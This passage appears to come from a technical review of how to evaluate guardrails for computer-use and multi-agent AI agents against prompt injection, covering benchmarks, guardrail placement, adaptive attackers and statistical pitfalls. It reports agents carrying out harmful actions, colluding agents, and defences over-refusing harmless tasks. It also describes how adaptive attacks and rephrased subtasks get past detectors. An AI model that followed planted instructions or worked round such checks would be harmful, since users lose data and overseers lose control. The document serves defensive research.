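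The drop in completed tasks came mainly from CaMeL itself. On 112 tasks from another benchmark, AssetOpsBench, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 points across the five models, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the same two drops averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points.

These agents all called tools rather than controlling a screen. CaMeL's planner has to know in advance what form each tool's output will take, whereas a GUI operator normally looks at the screen before choosing its next click. The results therefore don't show how much Multi-CaMeL would reduce performance on a desktop, or whether it would work there without major changes.

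A guardrail system can also check both the agents and the messages between them. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) puts checks inside each agent where the software allows it, and adds system-level checks on which agents may exchange messages and what they may send. For an agent bought as a hosted service, only the system-level checks are possible, because the developer can't access the agent's internals. With three 2026 models, MAS-Guard reduced ASR by 71.5% to 86.3% in relative terms, although again none of the six benchmarks involved screen control.

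The paper says MAS-Guard preserves performance on ordinary tasks, but its test for this is lenient. The completion rate only has to stay above the lower end of the undefended system's 95% confidence interval. If the undefended system completed 40 of 50 tasks, the interval would start at 67%, so a loss of 13 percentage points would pass. With fewer tasks, a larger loss would pass.

### Where to attach the guardrail in a test

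The evidence so far doesn't settle where a desktop guardrail should go. Ding and colleagues tested defences only on end-to-end agents, and *Architecture Matters* tested none. A developer with a CoAct-1-style system can find out by running it with no guardrail, with one at the orchestrator, with one at the GUI operator, and with both.

| Position | What the guardrail can check | What it is likely to miss |
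|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The user's request and each subtask before it goes out | Dangers that appear on the screen later |
| GUI operator | Each proposed action and the current screen | Conflicts with a purpose that the subtask leaves out |
| Both | All of the above | Facts spread over several subtasks, unless the two share a record |

All four versions are necessary because the two guardrails may catch the same attacks. Suppose ASR is 60% with neither guardrail, 35% with only the orchestrator's, 40% with only the operator's and 33% with both. The operator's guardrail prevents 20 harmful runs per hundred on its own, but only two when added to the orchestrator's. That may not be enough to justify checking every click.

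The operator's guardrail should also run in two forms, one that receives only the subtask and one that also receives the user's original request. The difference in ASR shows how much the lack of the original request affects the defence. False alarms should be compared too, since an action that looks odd given only a short subtask may make sense given the full request.

A guardrail may miss harm even when it is given the full request. *SEAM* (2026) is a benchmark of computer-use tasks in which the request and every screen look harmless on their own but are harmful in combination. For example, one subtask might show that a folder contains passwords, and a later one might share that folder with a supplier. If the system clears the operator's memory between subtasks, as CoAct-1 does, the operator sharing the folder has no record that it contains passwords. A guardrail for such cases needs a record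 of earlier screens or subtasks, and an evaluation can add a condition that provides one.

The threat matters as much as the position. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) provides software for changing the defence while keeping the attack, the task and the arrangement of agents the same. On coding tasks, two defences that check individual actions cut ASR by 60 points when one agent was working for the attacker, but gave no measurable protection when agents colluded.

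### Matching steps and recording stages

A fair comparison between architectures gives each the same total number of screen actions, for example 20. Evaluators should record the orchestrator's turns, tokens and time separately, because an end-to-end agent has no equivalent of an orchestrator turn.

Limits per subtask can also distort the comparison within one architecture. If blocked proposals count towards an operator's limit of five steps per subtask, and the guardrail blocks two, only three steps remain. The orchestrator may then have to reissue the subtask, so the guardrail uses up a turn as well as two steps. If blocked proposals don't count, the defended system gets extra attempts. Either way, the study should report how often runs hit each limit.

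The log for each run should record:

- who refused first, and whether that happened before or after the first subtask went out
- which guardrail stepped in, and whether it blocked the action or sent feedback
- whether the orchestrator then gave up, wrote a safer subtask or issued the same one again
- which model took the first harmful action, and whether the harm was completed

The third item matters because a refusal by the operator may not end the run. The orchestrator can rephrase the subtask, and an operator with no memory of refusing may accept it. Evaluators who count refusals would then credit the defence with a success in a run that ended in harm.

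*ORBIT* condenses part of such a log into one number. An AI judge gives each agent a score $C_i$ of 0 if it refused the attack, 0.5 if it planned harmful steps without carrying them out, and 1 if it carried them out. The average over the $n$ agents is the propagation depth:

$$PD = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_i$$

Depth, the fraction of agents that comply with an attack, is useful for comparing defences on one system because it shows whether the attack spread beyond the first agent. It is misleading for comparing systems of different sizes. If one agent emails the user's mailbox to an attacker and the others refuse, the depth is 0.5 in a system of two agents and 0.2 in a system of five, although the user has lost the same data.

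With 100 tasks and three repeats, testing the four placements with and without an attack takes 2,400 runs, the same number as the two-agent study described earlier. Giving the operator's guardrail the original request adds 600 runs if the tester tries it only in the version without an orchestrator guardrail. Testing an end-to-end agent on the same model, with and without the guardrail, adds 1,200. This comparison is worth including only if the aim is to learn whether the guardrail is less effective in a multi-agent system, so a developer who has already chosen the architecture can leave it out.

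## What goes wrong when agents with different backbones are compared?

A developer choosing a model for a computer-use agent may want to know which model a defence protects best. Published results rarely show this, because agents with different backbones differ in much more than their response to the defence. MirrorGuard, a defence that rewrites an agent's reasoning before the agent acts, is a useful case because two research groups have tested it on a total of seven agents.

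### How MirrorGuard learned to correct reasoning

Training MirrorGuard required thousands of examples of unsafe reasoning paired with corrections. Collecting these on real machines would have meant repeatedly running malware and deleting files, so Zhang and colleagues generated them in a text-only simulator. The simulator keeps a structured record of every open window and file, so a deleted file stays deleted. When the simulated agent acts, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) determines the consequences and updates the record. Ordinary program code then turns the record into a text description for the agent's next step.

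The simulated tasks tempt the agent to break a safety rule, such as a rule against downloading programs from untrusted sites. At each step, DeepSeek judged whether the agent's reasoning was safe. If it wasn't, an AI model wrote a correction that had the agent check the evidence first, for example by reading a web address or a file's details. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), a small model that can read screenshots, on 24,383 training examples. Of these, 39% contain safe reasoning that MirrorGuard should leave alone.

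In one of MirrorGuard's live examples, the user asks an agent to push a project containing a sensitive folder to GitHub. The undefended agent publishes everything. With MirrorGuard, the agent inspects the files first and doesn't push them.

When Zhang and colleagues trained the same small model on examples that DeepSeek had written without the simulator, UI-TARS-1.5 (2025) still behaved unsafely in 76.0% of runs, averaged over three kinds of task. With the simulator's examples, the rate was 20.4%. On GitHub tasks, it was 41.2% even with the full version.

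### One defence on six agents

The main test used RiOSWorld, a 2025 benchmark of 492 risky desktop tasks in 13 categories. Zhang and colleagues left out the two phishing categories, which left 404 tasks in 11 categories. One phishing category used copies of real websites that were identifiable as fake only by their address, and the other needed a live Gmail account that they couldn't reliably reset. They measured false refusals on 39 harmless OSWorld tasks. All six backbones date from 2025, and the first four agents share a ReAct scaffold.

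| Agent | Unsafe rate on RiOSWorld | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.9% → 7.7% | 55.2 points | 88% | 3 of 39 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 63.7% → 8.4% | 55.3 points | 87% | 0 of 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.3% → 6.3% | 53.0 points | 89% | 1 of 39 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 47.2% → 14.5% | 32.7 points | 69% | 3 of 39 |
| GUI-Owl | 57.1% → 19.2% | 37.9 points | 66% | 3 of 39 |
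| UI-TARS-1.5 | 66.5% → 13.0% | 53.5 points | 80% | 2 of 39 |

MirrorGuard greatly reduced harm on every agent, with an average false refusal rate of 5.13%. The rival defences were less consistent. Think Twice, which also corrects reasoning but was trained on text-only tool use, refused 28% of the harmless tasks with Claude-4-Sonnet and 95% with GPT-4.1. Another rival, a large Qwen model with nearly the same instructions as MirrorGuard but no special training, cut UI-TARS's unsafe rate on *OS-Harm* from 30.0% to 10.9% but left GUI-Owl's unchanged at 30.0%. A developer who tested that defence on only one of these two agents would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

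### A second group's results

Ding and colleagues tested MirrorGuard on UI-TARS-1.5-7B and on EvoCUA-8B, an openly available screen-control model from 2026. They also tested a safety system prompt on these two agents and on two Claude models from 2025. Most of their comparisons used the 50 OS-BLIND tasks mentioned earlier, on which Claude 4.5 Opus had always caused harm. They also ran the open models on all 300 tasks, and the baselines for this full set can be calculated from the results by category. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) without and with the defence, where an attack counts as successful if any of three runs of the task caused harm.

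| Agent and defence | 50 selected tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, MirrorGuard | 96% → 70% | 95.0% → 52.3% |
| EvoCUA-8B, MirrorGuard | 100% → 24% | 94.0% → 16.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B, safety prompt | 96% → 90% | 95.0% → 92.0% |
| EvoCUA-8B, safety prompt | 100% → 100% | 94.0% → 94.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet, safety prompt | 98% → 84% | not given |
| Claude 4.5 Opus, safety prompt | 100% → 50% | not given |

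MirrorGuard's effect on UI-TARS was much smaller here than in its developers' test. Its effect on EvoCUA was large, but it also refused 17 of 36 harmless OSWorld tasks with that agent (95% confidence interval about 30% to 65%). With UI-TARS it refused 2 of 39 (about 1% to 17%), and chance can't plausibly explain the difference.

Overcaution accounts for some of EvoCUA's improvement, though probably not all of it. If MirrorGuard had refused 47% of the hazardous tasks at random, and the same ones in every run, ASR would have fallen from 100% to 53%. It fell to 24%, so MirrorGuard seems to have refused or corrected dangerous tasks more often than harmless ones.

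It would be tempting to conclude that MirrorGuard is too cautious with EvoCUA and not cautious enough with UI-TARS. However, the two groups' tests differed in more than the backbone:

- **Hazards.** All OS-BLIND requests are harmless, and its largest category is credential phishing, a type of threat that Zhang and colleagues had left out. In 238 of the 404 RiOSWorld tasks that remained, the risk came from the user's request.
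- **Counting.** RiOSWorld's unsafe rate is a share of runs. If 70% of tasks go wrong in at least one of three runs, the share of harmful runs could be as low as 23%, which is still above the 13.0% that Zhang and colleagues measured for UI-TARS.
- **Steps.** Ding and colleagues allowed open models 20 steps. RiOSWorld's standard limit is 15.
- **Harmless tasks.** One group used 39 and the other 36, from the same small OSWorld set.
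- **Installation.** MirrorGuard's own developers connected it to the agents in one study, and outsiders did so in the other.

Ding and colleagues counted false refusals with MirrorGuard only for EvoCUA. Without the same count for UI-TARS, we can't tell whether the high rate came from the agent or from their setup. They also list an ASR of 1.8% for UI-TARS with MirrorGuard on *OS-Harm*, the same as the developers' result. That figure can't be a share of the benchmark's 150 tasks, since two tasks would be 1.3% and three would be 2.0%. They may have taken it from the earlier paper, so it is weak evidence that they replicated the result independently.

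### Different starting points

Without a defence, Claude-4-Sonnet caused harm in 5.5% of runs on *OS-Harm*, so it couldn't improve by more than 5.5 percentage points. MirrorGuard reduced its rate to zero, which gave Claude the smallest absolute reduction among the six agents but the largest relative one.

DeAction's live tests, described earlier, show the same problem on a single set of 50 attacks. All three backbones are from 2025:

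| Agent | ASR | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 54 points | 90.0% |
| OpenAI CUA | 42% → 4% | 38 points | 90.5% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 30 points | 93.8% |

DeAction apparently removed about nine-tenths of the successful attacks on each agent. The absolute reduction was largest for Claude and smallest for OpenCUA, mainly because the agents' baselines differed. The relative reduction was smallest for Claude and largest for OpenCUA, but these figures are too close to rank because they depend on the three, two and one attacks that still succeeded.

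The choice of tasks affects the baseline too. The safety prompt reduced Opus's ASR by 50 points on the selected tasks. A drop that large would be impossible on the whole of OS-BLIND, where Opus's ASR was 48.0%.

### Agents that fail and agents that refuse

A low baseline can mean that the agent is too weak to finish a harmful task. To measure this in *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether an agent intended the harm and used scripts to check whether it occurred. Across ten models from 2024 and 2025, agents intended harm in 84.93% of runs and completed it in 59.64%.

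The gap between intended and completed harm varied widely between backbones. On tasks that misuse office and media software, GPT-4o (2024) had an intention rate of 91.4% and completed the harm in 94.3% of runs. GPT-4.1 had an intention rate of 100% but completed the harm in only 14.2% of runs. A perfect defence would therefore have reduced completed harm by about 94 percentage points on GPT-4o and 14 on GPT-4.1, although both agents nearly always intended the harm.

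An agent's limited ability can also cause harm. Yang and colleagues found that agents often tried to close a pop-up, missed the small "X" and clicked the advertisement. A defence that corrects an agent's reasoning can do little to prevent such misclicks.

The ranking of agents can therefore change with the benchmark. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, UI-TARS with a safety prompt had an ASR of 19.2% on *VPI-Bench*, against 44.3% for Claude 4.5 Opus with no added defence. On *OS-Harm*, UI-TARS had the higher ASR, at 40.7% against 9.3%. Its lower ASR on *VPI-Bench* probably reflects its limited ability on that benchmark, which Cao and colleagues had already observed.

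A low baseline can also mean that the model already refuses many hazardous tasks. Without any added defence, Opus refused 145 of the 300 OS-BLIND tasks in all three runs, while UI-TARS and EvoCUA never explicitly refused any. The "defence off" condition is therefore different for Opus, because its built-in safety training stays in place.

A guardrail can look less effective on a safer model, even in relative terms, if the model already avoids the hazards that the guardrail catches best. Suppose 60 of 100 hazards are easy to recognise and 40 are difficult, and a guardrail catches 90% of the easy ones and half of the difficult ones. If an agent would fall for all 100, the guardrail catches 74, a 74% reduction. If a more cautious agent would fall for only the 40 difficult ones, the guardrail catches 20, a 50% reduction. A similar effect may explain why MirrorGuard's relative reduction on RiOSWorld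 was 69% for Claude-4-Sonnet and 89% for GPT-4.1, but the published totals are not enough to confirm this.

### Hidden reasoning, step limits and related models

Some defences can't work the same way on every backbone. Ding and colleagues didn't test MirrorGuard on Claude because they couldn't read or replace the model's raw reasoning. Zhang and colleagues had nevertheless run it on Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-4.1, in a scaffold that has the model state a thought before each action. Replacing that stated thought may have less influence on a model that also reasons privately. Commercial agent products such as OpenAI's Operator don't give outsiders even that much access. A study that tests a defence only on agents it can be attached to provides little evidence about other agents, and it should list the ones it excluded.

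Step limits can also give one model an advantage. Ding and colleagues gave the open models 20 steps but the Claude models 15, because Claude cost more to run. This probably made little difference for Opus without a defence, because extra steps could have raised its ASR from 48.0% to at most 51.7%. The limit matters more when a defence makes the agent use steps to check files or senders. Under a limit of 15, an agent that needs 14 steps for a task has only one left for checks, while an agent that needs eight has seven.

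The same prompt can also affect backbones differently. On the selected tasks, the same safety paragraph halved Opus's ASR but did not reduce EvoCUA's. A model trained mainly to control a screen may respond weakly to general instructions, or it may need them in a format closer to its training data. Testers can check this by running a few tasks with a common prompt and again with the prompt each model's developer recommends.

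A guardrail may also miss the same hazards as the agent. Suppose an agent falls for 30 of 100 hazards and a guardrail misses 20. About six harmful runs will get through if their mistakes are unrelated, but 20 will if the guardrail's misses are all among the agent's 30. Two models from the same family are more likely to make the same mistakes because they may share training data and image-processing components.

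MirrorGuard's corrector and two of the six backbones are Qwen models, and GUI-Owl and the openly released UI-TARS-1.5-7B are based on Qwen models. Relative reductions were between 66% and 88% on the four agents with Qwen or Qwen-based backbones, and between 69% and 89% on the unrelated Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-4.1. These ranges are so similar, and the agents so few, that the results don't show whether a shared model family weakened the defence. To test this directly, a researcher could run each agent with two guardrails, one from the agent's own model family and one from another, and see whether the related guardrail misses more of the agent's harmful actions.

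### Comparing each agent with itself first

Because of all these differences, a study should first measure how much the defence changes each agent, and only then compare those changes. For agents $A$ and $B$, with ASRs $p_0$ without the defence and $p_1$ with it, the difference of differences is

$$D = (p_{A0} - p_{A1}) - (p_{B0} - p_{B1})$$

MirrorGuard's results on the 50 selected OS-BLIND tasks give:

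| | Without MirrorGuard | With MirrorGuard | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 100% | 24% | 76 points |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 96% | 70% | 26 points |
| Difference of differences | | | 50 points |

If the two agents' results are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is about 31 to 69 points, so MirrorGuard reduced harm more on EvoCUA in this setup. The difference was 35 points on all 300 tasks, so selecting tasks inflated the difference.

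A researcher who has the result of every run can get a better interval by calculating $D$ for each task and then resampling whole tasks. The same calculation for completed harmless tasks would show whether the agent with the larger safety gain also had the larger drop in harmless tasks completed.

A common mistake is to conclude that a defence works on only one of two agents because its effect is statistically significant on that agent but not on the other. Suppose a defence reduces ASR by 20 points on agent A and 12 on agent B, each with a standard error of 7.5 points. The p-values are about 0.008 and 0.11. But the difference between the two reductions is eight points, with a standard error of 10.6 and a p-value of about 0.45, so the study provides almost no evidence that the defence works better on A.

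Detecting a difference in a defence's effect between two agents takes far more runs than detecting its effect on one agent. If 100 tasks are enough to detect a 20-point reduction on one agent, detecting a 10-point difference between the reductions on two agents takes about 800 tasks, assuming similar and independent errors. Each task also needs four runs instead of two, so the total rises from 200 runs to 3,200. Most published studies can detect only very large differences between agents.

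### Why percentage points and odds ratios can disagree

Researchers often test for differences between agents with logistic regression, which works with odds instead of percentages. The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so an ASR of 80% means odds of 4. The odds ratio compares the odds without and with the defence:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_0/(1-p_0)}{p_1/(1-p_1)}$$

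In the RiOSWorld results, MirrorGuard reduced harm by 53.0 percentage points on GPT-4.1 and 53.5 on UI-TARS, but it divided the odds of harm by about 22 on GPT-4.1 and about 13 on UI-TARS. A test for a difference between the agents would therefore find none in percentage points but might find a substantial one in odds.

The disagreement arises because percentages have fixed limits at 0 and 100. A defence that divides the odds by four would reduce an ASR of 80% to 50%, one of 50% to 20%, and one of 20% to about 6%. The odds ratio is the same each time, but the reductions are 30, 30 and 14 points. Point reductions can therefore differ between agents solely because their baselines differ, even when the defence changes the odds equally on every agent.

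Neither scale is always right. Percentage points show how many harmful runs a defence prevents, which is what someone deploying an agent needs to know. Odds ratios take some account of unequal baselines, but they become unstable when few harmful runs remain and infinite when none do. DeAction's odds ratios are 23.5 for Claude, 17.4 for OpenAI CUA and 23.1 for OpenCUA, which gives yet another ranking. One more successful attack on OpenCUA would have reduced its odds ratio to 11.3. A study should choose its main scale before seeing the results and publish the underlying counts so readers can calculate the others.

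### Varying the backbone and the scaffold separately

Even a large difference between two agents doesn't show that the backbone caused it if their scaffolds also differ. To separate the two, a researcher can run each backbone in each scaffold, with and without the defence. These are invented ASRs for two backbones, each working alone and in a multi-agent system:

| Scaffold | Backbone A | Backbone B | Difference between backbones |
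|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 60% → 20% (40 points) | 30% → 10% (20 points) | 20 points |
| Multi-agent system | 80% → 50% (30 points) | 50% → 40% (10 points) | 20 points |
| *Difference between scaffolds* | *10 points* | *10 points* | |

If the researcher had tested only A as a single agent and B in the multi-agent system, the reductions would have been 40 and 10 points. The researcher could easily have attributed the whole 30-point gap to the backbone, even though 10 points came from the scaffold.

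The effects of backbone and scaffold won't always be additive. If the defence had given B no protection in the multi-agent system, changing the scaffold would have reduced protection by 10 points with A and 20 with B. The study would then have to report each combination separately, because no single number would describe the backbone's effect.

The effect of changing an agent's architecture can depend on its backbone. In the OS-BLIND runs without a defence, moving from a single agent to CoAct-1 with a GPT-5 orchestrator raised the attack success rate of Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 19.7 percentage points but lowered that of UI-TARS by 2.7.

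In the RiOSWorld test of MirrorGuard, four backbones shared a ReAct scaffold, so they can be compared with the scaffold held constant. MirrorGuard reduced harm by 20.3 points less on Claude-4-Sonnet than on GPT-4.1. If both agents ran all 404 tasks once, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 28 points, so the backbone evidently mattered in that scaffold. GUI-Owl and UI-TARS used their own scaffolds, so their results can't be attributed to the backbone alone.

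Testing every combination of backbone and scaffold takes many runs. Two backbones and two scaffolds make four agents, and each needs clean and attacked tasks with and without the defence. With 100 tasks and three repeats, that is 4,800 runs, or 560 machine-hours at the timings assumed earlier. Some combinations may also be impossible, because a model trained for one set of screen commands may not work in another scaffold. A developer who has already chosen a scaffold can compare the backbones in that scaffold alone, which halves the number of runs, provided the conclusion names the scaffold.

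### A guardrail trained on several agents

Developers can also try to make a guardrail less dependent on one agent. *HazardAuditor* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a guardrail on recorded runs from four agent frameworks: Claude Code, Codex, Hermes and OpenClaw. These agents work largely through commands, files and online services. Each framework keeps its logs in a different format, so an adapter converts the logs into a common list of user messages, agent responses, tool calls and results. The guardrail reads this list, writes a short analysis and labels the run safe or unsafe.

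Feng and colleagues tested on 200 recorded runs from each framework, half of them unsafe, and kept the underlying test cases out of the training data. BraveGuard is an earlier guardrail trained on recorded runs and built on the same kind of small Qwen model.

| Framework | HazardAuditor's accuracy | BraveGuard's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 94.0% | 81.5% |
| Codex | 95.5% | 91.5% |
| Hermes | 86.5% | 77.0% |
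| OpenClaw | 87.5% | 71.0% |

HazardAuditor was more accurate on every framework and varied less between them. The common log format doesn't fully explain the improvement, most of which came from a further training stage that rewarded correct verdicts directly. Before that stage, after ordinary training on the converted logs, the same model scored only 74% to 91%, about the same as BraveGuard. HazardAuditor was also trained on runs from all four frameworks, so these results don't show how it would perform on a fifth. It reads only the first 16,000 tokens of a run, so it could miss harm that occurs late in the run if the agent produces long logs.

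A separate test on AgentHazard, a 2026 benchmark, varied the backbone. HazardAuditor's accuracy was 84.0% with GPT-5.5 (2026), 85.6% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026), 90.9% with Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) and 89.7% with Qwen3-235B (2025). The higher accuracy on Gemini may reflect a larger share of unsafe runs rather than better detection. Judging by the scores of guardrails that flagged almost nothing, about 74% of the GPT-5.5 runs and 93% of the Gemini runs were unsafe. Labelling every Gemini run unsafe would therefore have been about 93% accurate, compared with HazardAuditor's 90.9%.

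All of these are tests on recorded runs, so they don't show whether HazardAuditor would reduce harm equally well when attached to each agent.

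## Does the result hold against an attacker who adapts to the defence?

DeAction cut successful attacks by about 90%, but those attacks came from an older benchmark and weren't written with DeAction in mind. An adaptive attacker, who can adjust the attack to the defence, might have succeeded much more often.

Keeping the attack identical in both arms, as in the paired design described so far, measures protection only against known attacks.

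### Why a fixed set of attacks favours the defended arm

In this invented example, someone wrote attack X against the undefended agent and attack Y against the defended one:

| Attack | ASR without the defence | ASR with the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in both arms | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Y in both arms | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| The better attack for each arm | 60% (X) | 35% (Y) | 25 points |

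A benchmark that predates the defence contains attacks like X. Let $q_0(a)$ and $q_1(a)$ be the chances that attack $a$ succeeds without and with the defence. If $a^*$ is the best attack on the undefended agent, the fixed comparison and the adaptive one measure

$$q_0(a^*) - q_1(a^*) \qquad \text{and} \qquad q_0(a^*) - \max_a q_1(a)$$

The second can never be larger than the first, so under this assumption a fixed set of attacks either measures the benefit correctly or overstates it. Using only attacks like Y can understate the benefit.

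The attacker should have the same budget and the same freedom to adapt in runs with and without the defence. The budget covers the number of queries to the agent, the time or money allowed, and what the attacker sees after each failure. Once the search for an attack is over, the tester should freeze the chosen attack and score it on fresh runs, just as tasks chosen from a pilot should be scored on fresh runs.

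Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks (users' attempts to get past a model's safeguards) largely or completely failed against adaptive attacks.

In one small test, by contrast, an adapted attack did worse than fixed ones. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) studied Progent, which checks tool calls against rules in ordinary program code. With Qwen2.5-7B (2024) as the backbone, Progent cut ASR from 25.8% to 4.2% on fixed attacks, and an attack adapted to it reached only 2.6%. An attacker free to choose could have reused the fixed attacks and reached at least 4.2%, so the lower figure suggests that the adapted attack, a single handwritten template, was weak. Testers can avoid this problem by including the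 fixed attacks among the adaptive attacker's options.

### Ten queries against each web-agent defence

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, from November 2026, is the broadest adaptive test of defences for agents that use screenshots. Both of its main agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B (2025). One received only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and fields. Each was tested on 180 pages built from ten websites, and every page had a malicious pop-up.

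The defences were detectors that inspect the page, an action check (DeAction) and changes to the agent's prompt. In the fixed test, every defence faced the same pages. In the adaptive test, an automated attacker could query the defended agent up to ten times per page and saw how the defence responded. The testers then ran the selected page three more times. These are some of the ASRs, with averages over all ten defences for the screenshot agent and all 11 for the browser agent:

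| Defence | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | not tested | 89.3% | not tested |
| WARD-2B (detector) | 91.5% | 96.1% | 87.0% | 92.0% |
| SnapGuard (detector) | 24.3% | 78.3% | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| DeAction (action check) | 60.9% | 88.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| In-Context Defense (worked examples in the prompt) | 36.9% | 69.8% | 90.9% | 95.2% |
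| *Average of all defences* | *78.2%* | *91.9%* | *81.4%* | *92.0%* |

Most of the defences hardly worked even against the fixed pages, so letting the attacker adapt mainly weakened the few that had seemed effective. SnapGuard looked best in the fixed test, but nearly all its alarms came from how visually simple the screenshots were, and it lost most of its protection once the attacker could change the pages.

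The undefended agents were never tested against the adaptive attacker, so the table has no baseline for that attack. For the screenshot agent, two other detectors offer a rough substitute. Neither raised an alarm on the fixed pages, and the adaptive ASRs with them in place were 96.9% and 95.9%. If they also raised no alarms on the adapted pages, an undefended agent would have had an ASR of about 96% there too. On that assumption, the benefit falls from 68 points to 18 for SnapGuard, from 31 to 8 for DeAction, and from 55 to 26 for In-Context Defense. Subtracting DeAction's adaptive ASR from the undefended ASR on the fixed pages would have given a benefit of under four points, because only the defended agent would have faced the stronger attacker.

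DeAction's figures come from a different setup from the one its developers used. The testers ran it on Qwen3-VL-8B instead of GPT-5.1, and they scored it by replaying undefended runs and stopping each one at the first block, so the agent never received DeAction's feedback. On the browser agent, DeAction held up fairly well against attackers who adapted, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

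Changing the fixed set of attacks can matter as much as letting the attacker adapt. WARD-2B cut the attack success rate from 82.7% to zero on 52 pages from *VPI-Bench*, whose pop-ups state the malicious task openly. It barely reduced the rate on the new pages, where the pop-ups resemble ordinary notices.

The testers then retrained WARD-2B on the new pages, and ASR fell to zero for both agents. False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and to 76.7% for the browser agent. The testers report no new search for attacks that evade the retrained detector, so this is another result on a fixed set of attacks.

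The benchmark also has an example of the opposite bias. The testers took pages that had beaten SnapGuard on the Qwen screenshot agent and tried them on an agent built on Gemma-4-12B (2026). ASR was 95.2% both with and without SnapGuard. These pages resemble attack Y, so the result shows that an attacker can reuse them on another model, but it doesn't show that SnapGuard is useless there.

### How does success grow with the number of attempts?

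More attempts raise the chance of at least one success even if the attacker learns nothing from failure. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results on a test from the security firm Gray Swan after one attempt and within 15 attempts. The last column of the table below applies the earlier formula for repeated runs to the one-attempt rate. All three models in the table are from 2026.

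| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | Prediction for 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The actual figures are lower, probably because risk varies between scenarios, as it did between tasks in *RedTeamCUA*. The attempts also aren't adaptive, because they come from a fixed pool of 1,130 attacks that people wrote in a competition against earlier models. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't comparable with the rest because that model was one of the competition's targets.

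The Claude models ran without extra safeguards, while the other developers' models may have had some. The table therefore compares models but doesn't measure what a defence adds.

Anthropic's computer-use test does compare two arms. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, with and without probes that check what the agent reads for planted instructions. These are the results for models using extended reasoning, all from 2026:

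| Model | Successful attempts, without → with probes | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.54% → 0.25% | 1 → 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.14% → 5.11% | 7 → 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.25% → 1.46% | 4 → 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.82% → 0.46% | 4 → 3 |

The probes reduced the success rate per attempt by 28% to 54%. Across the four models, though, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 16 of the 56 combinations of model and scenario, the same number as without probes. For Opus 5, the rates correspond to 15 successes without probes and seven with them, all in a single scenario. The probes would hardly help against an attacker who can try 200 times, although they would help against one who tries only once.

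With only 14 scenarios, a few cases can change the percentages a lot. For an agent that operates a screen with Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), VentureBeat reports attack success rates after 200 attempts of 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them, which match 11 and 8 of the 14 scenarios. Even if the safeguards protected three scenarios and made none newly vulnerable, McNemar's exact test would give a p-value of 0.25.

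Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with ample computing power, and argue that a defence isn't secure if an attacker can break it with a day's work on ordinary hardware. Anthropic calls its own tests deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment and risk detection each time they try. Both positions are reasonable. The right size for the attacker's budget depends on whether the attacker can practise on a copy of the agent, which anyone can do with a product on general sale, at least until the provider notices.

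A study can report attack success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts, both with and without the defence, rather than choosing a single number of attempts. Narisetty and colleagues cite success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% at those three points for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) in coding environments.

### What zero successes in 129 scenarios can show

In Anthropic's browser test for Opus 5, professional attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. The test compared runs without safeguards to runs with auto mode, which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded when the model used extended reasoning, compared with none under auto mode.

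The 3.7% is a share of attempts, so it isn't comparable with zero successes in 129 scenarios. Counted by scenario, successes fell from 11 of 129 to none (p ≈ 0.001), so auto mode evidently helped.

That doesn't make the true rate zero. If an attacker would succeed in a share $p$ of such scenarios, the chance of seeing no success in 129 is $(1-p)^{129}$. The largest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

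$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 2.3\%$$

When no attack succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate is approximately three divided by the number of scenarios. Here, that limit could be about one scenario in 43. Lowering it to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 scenarios without a successful attack.

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent and representative of those the agent will meet. Ten attempts at one scenario aren't ten independent tests, so we can't divide by all 1,290 attempts, which would give a limit of 0.23%. We also can't add in the zeros for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5, because those models faced the same 129 scenarios. Opus 4.8 with auto mode had one success, which isn't distinguishable from none.

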